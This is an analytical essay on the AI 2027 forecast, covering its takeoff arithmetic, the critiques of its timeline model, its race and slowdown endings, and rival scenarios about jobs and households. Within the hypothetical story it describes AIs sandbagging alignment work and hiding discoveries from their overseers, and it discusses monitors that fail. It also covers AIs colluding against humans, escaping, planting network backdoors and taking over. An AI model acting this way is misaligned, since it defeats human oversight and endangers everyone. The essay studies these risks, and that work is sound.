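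Agent-3 follows in March. Earlier models worked through long problems by writing notes to themselves in English, which researchers could read. Agent-3 instead passes large sets of numbers back to itself. A token, the word fragment a model normally writes, carries about 17 bits, and the new channel could carry more than a thousand times as much. This makes Agent-3 more capable, but people can no longer follow its reasoning. AI Futures Project thought the first AIs to automate research might still reason in mostly honest English, in which case the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

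The misalignment comes from ordinary training. OpenBrain mainly rewards its systems for succeeding at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where it can check the answer. Agent-3 learns to flatter people and make weak results look strong, though it isn't plotting against anyone. Agent-4, which arrives in September, is better at AI research than any human. Its goals are to continue its research and gain influence, and it hardly cares about people. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

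The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some alignment research when random noise disrupts their thinking, as if they normally used some of their intelligence to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. Each result could be a false alarm. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more, while others at the company reply that the case is unproven and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

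In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House puts officials on a joint Oversight Committee with the company's leaders. The story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending at the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4.

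### Fifty times faster

The pace of the story depends on the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. AI 2027 applies the multiplier only to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods of turning computing power into ability. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments.

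About half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power. In the story, AI speeds up the work on algorithms, but computing power grows at its normal rate. If the multiplier is *m*, overall progress is therefore about (*m* + 1) / 2 times as fast as normal. The table applies this formula to the multipliers in the story. The team's own figures for overall progress are rounder, at about 2 for March 2027 and about 5 for June.

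| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times normal | 1.25 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | 2 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 times | 5.5 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times | 25.5 times |

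In March, OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only four times faster, even though the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3. It takes about four copies to do the work of one top programmer, so together they amount to 50,000 programmers working at 30 times human speed, or the equivalent of 1.5 million people. Progress speeds up much less than this because coding is only part of research. If coding took up three-quarters of a project, making it instantaneous would make the project only four times faster. Someone still has to decide which experiments are worth running, and Agent-3 is not yet very good at that.

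By September, Agent-4 has better judgement than any human researcher, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Each copy does about a year of thinking every week, and together they do as much thinking as 15 million people. OpenBrain had about 3,000 staff in early 2026, so its research would be thousands of times faster if it sped up in proportion to the amount of thinking.

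The team puts the multiplier at only about 50, because researchers have to test their ideas on computer chips that run no faster than before. If an experiment needs a thousand chips for a week, Agent-4 has to wait that week for the result, which it experiences as a year. Adding more copies doesn't help if every chip is already busy. OpenBrain still makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week, but this matches Agent-4's thinking speed only by coincidence.

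Even a factor of 50 would be hard to reach with a limited supply of chips, because Agent-4 would have to learn about 50 times as much from each hour of computing. If human researchers ran 100 experiments and learned something important from two of them, Agent-4 would have to choose so well that all 100 were as useful as those two, or find ways to run many more small ones. Nobody has seen a research team with such an advantage, so no existing company can confirm the estimate.

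A high multiplier also doesn't mean progress can go on forever. In the team's example, ordinary research halves the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days. But if ordinary research would have run out of improvements after five to ten years, the AIs would reach the same limit in about 18 to 37 days.

The team used this reasoning to date its milestones. In March 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the coding of the best human engineer in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. By August it has a superhuman AI researcher, which can do all the thinking that AI research requires. In the race ending, an AI vastly better than the best human researcher follows in November, and superintelligence in December. For each step, the team estimated how long humans alone would need, then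 shortened that time to account for AI's help. For example, if people would need four years and the multiplier averaged 10, the step would take about five months.

### The curve that reaches infinity

All the later dates depend on when the superhuman coder arrives. To estimate this, Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and about every four months since then. The forecasters extended this trend to the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need at 80 percent reliability, which Lifland set at ten years of work and Jurkovic at a month and a half.

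The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, examined the code and objected most strongly to one of its growth curves. The forecasters had given a probability of roughly 40 percent to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. It starts at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The time needed for *n* doublings, in months, is then:

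4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The first ten doublings take about 29 months, the next ten take about ten months, and all the later ones fit into less than six months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second. The simulation's most common date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

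titotal accepted that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be useful for a few years, but the forecasters then need a good reason to choose it over others. They argued that a person who can do a week-long task needs few extra skills to do a year-long one. titotal doubted this, because an amateur can often get through a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long project takes experience. titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a few months.

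Other objections concerned how the team presented its work. Even the curve it called "exponential" grew faster than an exponential, because the simulation added a speed-up from AI help. The supplement showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Members of the team had also shared a graph of the story's predicted trend that did not come from the model.

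Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo in the comments under *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He agreed that the graph was misleading and that the team should have explained the other two points clearly. He also dropped one argument for faster growth after titotal showed that it supported the opposite conclusion. The team paid titotal a $500 bounty. But he defended the accelerating curve, at least for very long tasks, because going from 100 years of work to 1,000 seems easier than going from one day to ten. He considered the model the best available and challenged critics to build a better one.

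titotal answered that the curve would take AI from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks. AI help could not explain the jump, because the model counted that separately, and a company could not add enough chips, data or staff in so short a time. This is a strong objection to the curve's later stages. It matters less for Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half than for Lifland's ten years.

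The team's longer reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, rejected most of the criticisms and argued that modelling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed titotal's work but said titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. This objection is fair because 11 data points cannot settle which curve is right, but so few points also give little support to a precise date. Readers could easily have mistaken the forecasters' judgement for a calculation.

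Lifland had put a revised model on the website before titotal's post appeared. The revised model treated the 10 percent figure as uncertain, and its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for the superhuman coder, with a 25 to 40 percent chance of one by the end of 2027. In December 2025 the team replaced the graph on its website with one from a real run of the original model.

titotal examined only the date of the first milestone, so the criticism leaves the account of misalignment untouched. A later date would still change more than the calendar. According to the *Footnotes*, the team would also expect a slower takeoff if the superhuman coder took longer to arrive, because difficulty at one stage suggests difficulty at the next.

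### The most likely year and the median

Even before these revisions, the authors' medians for human-level AI ranged from 2028 to 2035, later than their most likely year, 2027. A median is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. It can fall well after the most likely year because AI could arrive only a little earlier than expected but might arrive decades later.

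Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, and spreads the other 45 percent over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and there is a 70 percent chance that 2027 will end without human-level AI.

When the team published the scenario, they explained the difference in its first footnote, and Alexander subtitled his blog post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Many readers missed the point, understandably, since the title names a year and the plot moves month by month. Setting the story in the median year would not have been simple either, because the authors' medians differed by up to seven years.

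## The two endings of AI 2027, and what a pair of endings can show

In October 2027, the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* decides whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, the AI its safety team suspects of working against the company. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so only two of the ten members have to change sides. Readers of the website choose which ending to follow.

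The safety team tells the committee that the whole project now depends on Agent-4. Its opponents answer that slowing down would give up the American lead, unless the government attacked the Chinese project or won a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests continuing at almost full speed, with extra safety training and closer monitoring. Many committee members also have a selfish reason to continue, because they would lose power in a slowdown.

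### The race ending

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4's goals unchanged. Agent-4 then has an alignment problem of its own, because it must build a successor that will serve it. Its own drives are muddled, so it gives Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 in November and leaves the older models to monitor it. Agent-2 and Agent-3 can't keep up, and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

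Senior officials soon talk to Agent-5 for hours every day. It gives excellent advice and trades favours. AI Futures Project chose not to give it the power to persuade anyone of anything, and thinks the plot would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control.

In 2028 the economy booms. Agent-5 warns American generals about terrifying Chinese weapons, and the Chinese AIs give Beijing the same warning about America, so both countries put AI in charge of more of their forces. The leading Chinese system, DeepCent-2, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It supposedly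 wants everyone to flourish, but it actually serves the two misaligned AIs.

Consensus-1 then waits, because it cares more about certain success than about speed. People live on a generous basic income, and most conclude that alignment has been solved. In mid-2030, when humans get in the way of its expanding factories, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors. It keeps scans of the victims' brains, which is why, according to a footnote, "arguably" only a few people died. On the last page, Earth's civilisation has a glorious future, "but not with us". Rings of satellites circle the sun, and human-like creatures sit in imitation offices, excitedly approving of everything they see.

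### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that connects half a million copies of Agent-4, so the copies have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question saved copies from different weeks separately, and the copies contradict one another. Agent-4 has largely worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems, and has hidden the discovery in order to use it to make the next AI serve Agent-4 instead of the company's rules. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

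The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without somebody noticing. The researchers try many training methods on it and compare its thoughts with the goals they intended. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which has those goals and helps them oversee a stronger model, Safer-3. Superintelligence arrives in April with Safer-4, only four months later than in the race ending.

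OpenBrain can tolerate the delay because the president uses emergency powers to shut down the leading projects at five rival American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. China has no such reserve of computing power, and its company relies on a quick alignment method that fails.

In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of space, with Safer-4 getting the larger share. They also design a new AI, called Consensus-1 as in the other ending, to enforce this bargain, which a public peace treaty hides. Safer-4 reports everything to the White House, while DeepCent-2 lies to Beijing.

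The American vice president wins that year's election. Over the next two years, robots become common, many diseases become curable and a basic income ends poverty, though the gap between rich and poor grows enormously. The AIs plan a bloodless coup that brings elections to China. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

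The Oversight Committee, now ten to twenty executives and officials, still controls the AIs, and the story leaves open how the committee will use them. Members who believe in democracy could alert Congress, and control might pass from there to the public. Or an ambitious group could purge the others and rule indefinitely, using a superintelligence to identify the methods least likely to fail. In a note on the race ending, AI Futures Project borrows the word "Conditioners" from C. S. Lewis, who used it for people able to shape all later generations as they please. The Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and the committee in the slowdown ending.

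### Why the hopeful ending was harder to write

The team wrote the race ending first, then wrote what AI Futures Project calls "a more hopeful way things could end", starting from roughly the same premises. The second ending took several attempts and, according to the team's notes, was harder to write because the story had to reach a good outcome from a difficult situation. It is therefore closer to Kim Stanley Robinson's way of working than the race ending is.

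The race ending of AI 2027 is what the team thought most plausible after the events of 2027. The slowdown ending is the most likely way the team could see for humans to stay in control from there, and a forecaster can believe that while still thinking the whole route improbable. The website presents the endings as equal choices, which makes this difference easy to miss.

The team endorses neither course. It thinks the vote to slow down is better than the vote to race, but it disagrees with many later decisions in both branches and calls the slowdown's technical assumptions optimistic. It promised separate policy recommendations. These became the plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios reported in July 2026. The team also wrote that many people, notably at Anthropic and OpenAI, seemed to be aiming for something like the slowdown ending, and asked them to publish their own scenarios.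 In a footnote, it added that most of these people are arguably aiming for something closer to the race, believing that their AIs won't be misaligned.

### Same machines or same laboratory

The two societies in *Manna* have similar machines but different owners. Marshall Brain assumes that the robots do what their makers intended, so readers learn to ask who owns them. In *AI 2027*, the same company and much the same committee are nominally in charge in both endings, and the outcome depends on the AI's goals. Owning a share of OpenBrain would not save anyone in the race ending. Brain's question matters again in the slowdown ending, where the AI obeys a small group.

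An ordinary citizen in 2029 could hardly tell which ending she was living in. In both, people lose their jobs and are happy about it, new medicines arrive every week, investors become trillionaires, and the United States and China have made peace. Some sentences about the economy are nearly identical in the two endings. The pair is most useful for showing, more clearly than a single ending could, that years of prosperity and good behaviour would be weak evidence that an AI is aligned.

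The pair is less reliable as a lesson about causes. Ideally, two stories that share a beginning would differ in only one respect, so that readers could see its effect. Brain changes the laws and the political system as well as the ownership. In *AI 2027* only the vote differs at first, but the slowdown also requires the researchers to catch Agent-4 in a lie and find a training method that works, all within about three months, and the vote guarantees neither. If the training method can succeed or fail whichever way the vote goes, there are four possible outcomes, and the story shows two.

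| Committee's vote | The attempt to fix the AI's goals fails | The attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The race ending | People stay in control, and the safety team seems to have worried too much |
| Slow down | An AI takes over anyway, some months later | The slowdown ending |

Suppose the attempt has a 5 percent chance of success after a vote to continue and a 30 percent chance after a vote to slow down. Slowing down would make a good outcome six times as likely, but the attempt would still fail seven times out of ten. Someone who has read only the two endings could easily conclude that the right vote is enough for a good outcome.

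### Harms on the slowdown's miracles

Max Harms broadly agrees with the forecast. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that gives only his own views, he calls the race ending the only realistic path in the story. He thinks the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and describes it as an exercise in hope.

His most damaging objection is to Agent-4's passivity. In the story, Agent-4 stays in its data centre because an escape attempt might give it away. Harms points out that a real Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down. He expects it to escape as a precaution and prepare some way to retaliate if it is shut down. If he is right, the October vote would come too late, whatever its result.

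The team had listed reasons why an AI might try to escape, though it thought the risks to the AI would usually outweigh the benefits. When a reader suggested online that Agent-4 could plant a hidden way back into the company's network, a team member agreed that this was plausible. He wrote that no player in the team's games had done it, perhaps for lack of imagination, and he thought it was the best objection they had received so far. His concession is a large one because the hopeful ending depends on OpenBrain being able to switch Agent-4 off.

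Harms also doubts that the researchers could trust Safer-2, because they keep trying training methods until one produces good thoughts. Selecting for AIs that look safe can produce an AI that is merely good at looking safe. OpenBrain avoids rewarding Safer-1 directly for pleasant-looking thoughts, which helps, but choosing training methods by how the resulting thoughts look still creates some weaker pressure toward looking safe.

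His other doubts are about people. He thinks national leaders would ask for better oversight of the AI when they needed a different kind of AI, and that a country that went back to an older model would soon fall behind. He also finds the calm American election hard to believe. The team has already admitted that its slowdown needs luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", so he and the team disagree mainly about how much luck it needs.

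### Buterin and Kaveh on the extinction

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the race ending in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's ability to defend themselves roughly where it is today. Yet by 2029 in the same story, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing, and he thinks a world with such technology would also have much better protection against disease.

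Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne infections by a factor of 4, immediate detection by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 other people if nobody is immune, so with these defences that patient would infect at most one person, and the outbreak would stop growing. An engineered weapon could be worse than measles, but Buterin's argument doesn't require perfect defences, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partial failure.

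He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software companies could use advanced AI to find the flaws in a program before releasing it, and people could have their own AI to warn them when another one was manipulating them. He says all this would work only if Consensus-1 did not control every local security force, could not hack all the defences at once, and did not control what everyone reads and hears.

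In the race ending, Consensus-1 meets none of these limits by 2030. Buterin writes that the world's second-strongest AI could install the sensors and filters, but in the story that AI is DeepCent-2, which has already joined the other side. His argument is therefore stronger against the events of 2027 and 2028, when only two AIs matter in the story. It also applies to the slowdown ending, where everyone's survival depends on a single superintelligence staying aligned. He would rather spread defensive technology widely than help one well-meaning company win. Kokotajlo took Buterin's essay seriously enough to republish its text, according to the later LessWrong post *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*.

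*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible and could be misaligned. Kaveh, a physicist who also writes science fiction, objects that forecasters spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then describe extinction in "two or three vague paragraphs". In his view, they treat the world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always wins. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and he doubts that anyone could prepare a worldwide attack in secret.

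The complaint about length is fair, since the killing takes up one paragraph. The objection about secrecy is weaker, because Consensus-1 doesn't have to hide its factories. Governments have approved them, and the officials who might investigate an attack rely on Consensus-1's advice.

The story's own figures support Kaveh on speed. At the end of 2028, the new factories make a million robots a month. The team writes that the story's economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 32 times. An economy that now doubles every 20 years would double about every seven and a half months. At that rate, the factories would be making fewer than four million robots a month by early 2030, or about four times as many machines as American car factories produce today. Yet by then the robot economy has filled "large parts of the ocean". The robot economy could grow faster than the economy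 as a whole, and the team suggests that robots might eventually double in weeks, but for the plot to work, they would have to reach that pace within about a year.

Harms doubts the extinction for a different reason. He thinks a superintelligence that had already won would not need a biological weapon and might keep humans as something like pets. If either he or Kaveh is right, the last pages of the race ending would have to change, but the loss of control in December 2027 would not, because it depends on officials trusting Agent-5, and by 2030 nobody can withdraw that trust.

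### Outcomes that neither ending shows

The team never claimed that these were the only two possibilities. It explored many other branches while writing and invited readers to add their own. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025) describes another possibility, in which a company chief effectively becomes dictator of the world. Neither ending includes this, though the team considers it "all-too-plausible". In the same post, the team calls the committee's extreme power in the slowdown ending a "less-than-desirable" part of that outcome.

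Harms had complained that real American companies were much closer together than those in *AI 2027*, and a member of the team replied that he had come to agree. In another scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain slowed down for even a few weeks, it could lose first place.

Superintelligence still arrives soon in all these stories. *A Medium Scenario* (2025) classes futures as "low" if new AI changes little, "medium" if it changes a great deal without reaching superintelligence, and "high" if superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. Both endings of *AI 2027* are "high". CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* also includes a scenario with two endings, but in it AI runs short of good training data and progress stalls. Smaller, cheaper systems spread widely,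 and by 2029 they have brought either resilience and trust or a wave of cyberattacks. Most people's lives in such a world would depend on ordinary regulation and security, which hardly matter in *AI 2027* after the vote.

Other decisions in *AI 2027* matter besides the committee's vote. In the race ending, the president could still accept China's offer in November. In the slowdown ending, Safer-3 suggests a compromise with China in February 2028, but the president chooses to try to win instead. The most important choice may come seven months before the committee meets, when OpenBrain lets Agent-3 think in a form that people can't read. If the story had split there, a few researchers and executives would have made the choice, and the public would not have known there was one to make.

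## Laboratories and governments, or workers and households: who the story is told through (2025–2026)

In *AI 2027*, only about 250 people know in January 2027 what OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-2, can do. A note by the AI Futures Project lists 200 company employees, ten of whom work on alignment, and 50 government officials. The group includes several Chinese spies and amounts to roughly one person for every 1.4 million Americans. These people, the leaders of the United States and China, and the AIs make almost every decision in the scenario.

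The scenario describes OpenBrain's researchers more closely than any other workers. By June 2027 most of them have nothing useful left to do. The best still suggest ideas, but the AIs often reply that they tested the idea three weeks ago. The researchers work longer and longer hours because they know that "these are the last few months that their labor matters". Junior programmers outside the company are losing their work too, but the scenario doesn't describe their experience.

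OpenBrain's staff also have more influence than other workers. In October the White House considers replacing the company's chief executive, then backs off after intense protests from employees. An anti-AI protest by 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026 changes nothing in the story.

AI Futures Project gives most institutions a small role because it thinks Congress and the courts would be too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. In its view, the company only has to keep the executive branch happy.

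### Polls, protests and a basic income

Ordinary people appear in *AI 2027* in short passages and footnotes. The table collects the main ones, with a question that each leaves open.

| When | What happens to ordinary people | What readers don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Junior software engineers struggle to find work, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal. | What the engineers do instead |
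| July 2027 | One in ten Americans, mostly young, considers an AI a close friend. 25 percent approve of OpenBrain and 60 percent disapprove. | Whether the critics stop using its products |
| August 2027 | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance. | Which jobs the training is for |
| October 2027 | AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. Unemployment has risen by 1 percent in a year. | Where most of the displaced workers went |
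| 2028, both endings | People who lose their jobs are "happy to be replaced". | How much money they get, and under what law |
| 2029, race ending | Most people live on a basic income and enjoy "hyper-entertainment". | What a day in such a life is like |

The October figures are hard to reconcile. If 20 of every 100 workers had remote jobs in 2024, AI now does five of those jobs, but only one more worker is unemployed than a year earlier. Most of the other four must have found new work, retired or stopped looking. AI Futures Project says AI has created some jobs and that economists disagree about its effects. But if the new jobs pay half as much as the old ones, many families will be in financial trouble while the unemployment rate looks normal.

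The story gives little explanation for people's contentment in 2028 beyond fast-growing tax revenue and politicians who become generous with it on the AIs' advice. Legislators would still have to set the payments by law, and a family with a large mortgage would need larger payments than a single renter.

The plot does explain why households feel so little before that. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself, which gives officials "some breathing room before any job loss". It doesn't release a cheaper version of Agent-3 until July 2027, five months before superintelligence. Most employers have barely begun to reorganise by the time the committee votes.

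In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee votes to slow down partly because of immense public pressure. The two endings split only at that vote, so the public is just as angry in the race ending, but its anger has no effect. A month later, most Americans in the race ending want to negotiate with China, and the president refuses. In the slowdown ending, the committee gives both parties equal access to its AI during the 2028 election, partly because it fears how Congress, the courts and voters would react if it didn't. Public opinion can matter in this world, but readers can't tell why it affects the vote in one ending and not the other.

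### The view from Europe

European governments have little more influence in *AI 2027* than American workers. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI safety institute before deploying them, but it counts only a public release as deployment, so the British government knows nothing about Agent-3. After the leak in October, European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, but a committee of American executives and officials decides whether to pause.

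The Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations gives such governments a larger role. In its scenario of stalled progress, a European regulator can affect whether cheap AI systems bring trust or cyberattacks, because the danger comes from many ordinary systems on her own territory. In a takeoff inside one American company, the same regulator would mostly wait for news. Which official a writer chooses therefore depends on where they expect AI to be dangerous.

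### Managers who keep their staff

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) is an online scenario in three parts. Like *AI 2027*, it has an impersonal narrator who reports events in the present tense, but no single company or committee drives the events. Rudolf spends much of the text on markets, office life and culture.

His account starts with cheap software. By 2027 a simple app costs a few dollars to make and a very complicated program between $100 and $10,000. Anyone can copy a product, so prices fall and investors become nervous. Rudolf thinks managers would hesitate to fire their programmers, because some don't understand the technology and are afraid of breaking something, while others understand it but don't want to run a smaller department. Companies almost stop hiring new software engineers, while people who already have jobs work fewer hours and spend more of them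 supervising AIs. Those who lose out are young, few in number and unlikely to vote, so politicians can ignore them.

A story set in a laboratory would leave out this cause of delay, which is the career interests of middle managers at other companies. The delay also means that employers have less use for the more independent AI agents that arrive in 2027, because simpler systems have already taken over much of the routine digital work.

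By 2029 everything on a screen has become a wonderland, while most of the physical world looks much the same. A driver can listen to a pop song about her trip home from the grocery store. OpenAI sells several hundred thousand household robots but delivers only about 15,000 that year. Hundreds of thousands of small groups follow ideologies created with AI, and a few grow into large cults.

Rudolf also describes a political danger he calls the "intelligence curse", which *AI 2027* mostly leaves until the end. Governments look after their people partly because they need workers and taxpayers, and that reason weakens once machines produce most of the wealth. In his scenario, some politicians privately realise by 2027 that an economy run by AI would not need a large population.

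People are still alive in 2040, and their AIs generally obey them. Robot factories on Mars are multiplying so fast that they will cover the planet by 2055. But millions of obedient AIs compete on behalf of different owners, and the future increasingly depends on "what propagates fastest" rather than on what anyone wanted. The ending resembles the gradual loss of control in Paul Christiano's essay.

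Some readers found the pace implausible, and one complained that AI progress seemed to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Rudolf replied that AI research keeps speeding up in his scenario, but that by then almost nothing is held up by a lack of intelligence, and the delays come from experiments, factories, permits and human decisions. This assumption largely explains his choice of viewpoint, because a writer has to follow managers and regulators if they set the pace. Rudolf's office workers would matter much less if the AIs could quickly find ways around such obstacles, as the reader expected.

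### A memo from June 2028

The most widely discussed account of AI and the household economy came from an investment research firm, CitriniResearch. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), which news reports called "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", appeared on 22 February 2026 as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. The preface describes it as "a scenario, not a prediction". The narrator, an analyst who usually writes as "we", looks back on two years of economic decline. Unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies has fallen 38 percent from its peak.

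In the memo, AI improves, so companies lay off office workers and use part of the savings to buy more AI. The workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and cut costs by replacing more staff with AI, and the cycle repeats. Software companies suffer early because many charge per user, so a large customer that cuts 15 percent of its staff also cancels 15 percent of its subscriptions.

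CitriniResearch uses an example to explain why a recession doesn't slow AI down, even though companies usually invest less in one. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, yet its total costs have fallen by $15 million. AI suppliers can therefore prosper while the people who buy from their customers grow poorer.

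The losses fall mainly on people with high incomes, and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending. One of the narrator's friends earned $180,000 a year as a product manager at a software company. She was laid off, searched for work for six months, and now makes $45,000 driving for Uber. Many others do the same, which lowers pay for existing drivers. High earners can live on savings for two or three quarters, so the damage appears late in official figures.

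The trouble then spreads to lenders. Software companies default on loans made on the assumption that their customers would keep renewing, and some of the money behind those loans belongs to families who bought annuities from life insurers. Mortgages come next. Unlike many American home loans in 2008, which were bad from the start, the mortgages in the memo went to borrowers with excellent credit and steady jobs, but those jobs have since lost much of their value.

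Government reacts slowly. Tax revenue depends heavily on wages, so it falls just as more people need help. Congress argues about a tax on AI computing, and protesters block the entrances to Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks. CitriniResearch never says whether government help comes in time. It ends by returning to February 2026, when share prices are near their record high, and telling readers they can still prepare.

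Barro's *Good Things Are Good* reports that shares in several companies named in the memo, including DoorDash, ServiceNow and Blackstone, fell especially sharply on the Monday after publication. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that "a self-published work of fiction" had perhaps for the first time helped push the market down. The memo was at most one cause, since fears about AI had already set off several waves of selling over the previous year.

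Financial firms and commentators replied within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported that the trading firm blamed the alarm on ignorance of basic macroeconomics. Barro thought it implausible that a rise in productivity, from AI or anything else, would cause a financial crash. He asked readers to imagine a couple who both keep their jobs, as most workers do in the memo. If services became cheaper, they could buy more. CitriniResearch expects them to save instead, because they fear losing their jobs next.

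The argument is weakest in explaining why total spending would keep falling. The company in the example cuts $30 million from its payroll. Half of that pays for AI, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. Shareholders, customers and the builders of data centres can all spend that money. The decline continues only if they spend much less of it than the dismissed staff would have, or spend it too late to prevent the defaults. That could happen, since rich shareholders tend to save more than salaried families, but the memo doesn't show that the difference would be large enough.

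Bloch (2026) answered CitriniResearch in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, another memo set on the same date, in which unemployment is 3.1 percent. He argued that the pessimistic case relies on assumptions that two centuries of new technology have repeatedly proved wrong. CitriniResearch had anticipated this argument, writing that earlier inventions created new jobs that only people could do, whereas AI is improving at the tasks displaced workers would turn to. The two therefore disagree about what AI can do, and they would still disagree if both had chosen a different narrator.

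### One insurance office, told twice

An invented example shows what each viewpoint leaves out. A writer who follows a laboratory might describe the automation of office work like this:

In March a laboratory finishes training a model that can handle an insurance claim from the first phone call to the final payment. In one out of fifty tests, it reports having read a document it never opened. The safety team asks for six weeks to find out why. A rival plans to release a similar model in April, so the chief executive allows ten days. The team retrains the model until the fault no longer appears in the tests, and the company releases it. By summer, insurers are buying all the capacity the laboratory can supply.

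A writer who follows a household might tell it this way:

In June an insurer in Ohio tells Dana, who has handled claims there for eleven years, that her department of forty will shrink to six. She stays until October to correct the new system's mistakes, and twice she finds it has rejected a claim without opening the doctor's letter. Her manager thanks her and asks her to work faster. She and her husband cancel their new kitchen, so a local builder loses three weeks' work. In February she takes a job at a garden centre for half her old pay. The owner has no reason to offer more because so many people are applying. Her daughter drops out of an accounting course. At the next election, Dana votes for a candidate who wants to tax AI.

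Only the first version explains why the system came out in the spring with a fault its developers had not understood. Dana knows nothing about the rival or the ten days, and she may blame her manager for a decision that competition had made hard to avoid. If the model's false reports were an early sign of misalignment, the safety team was also best placed to investigate them.

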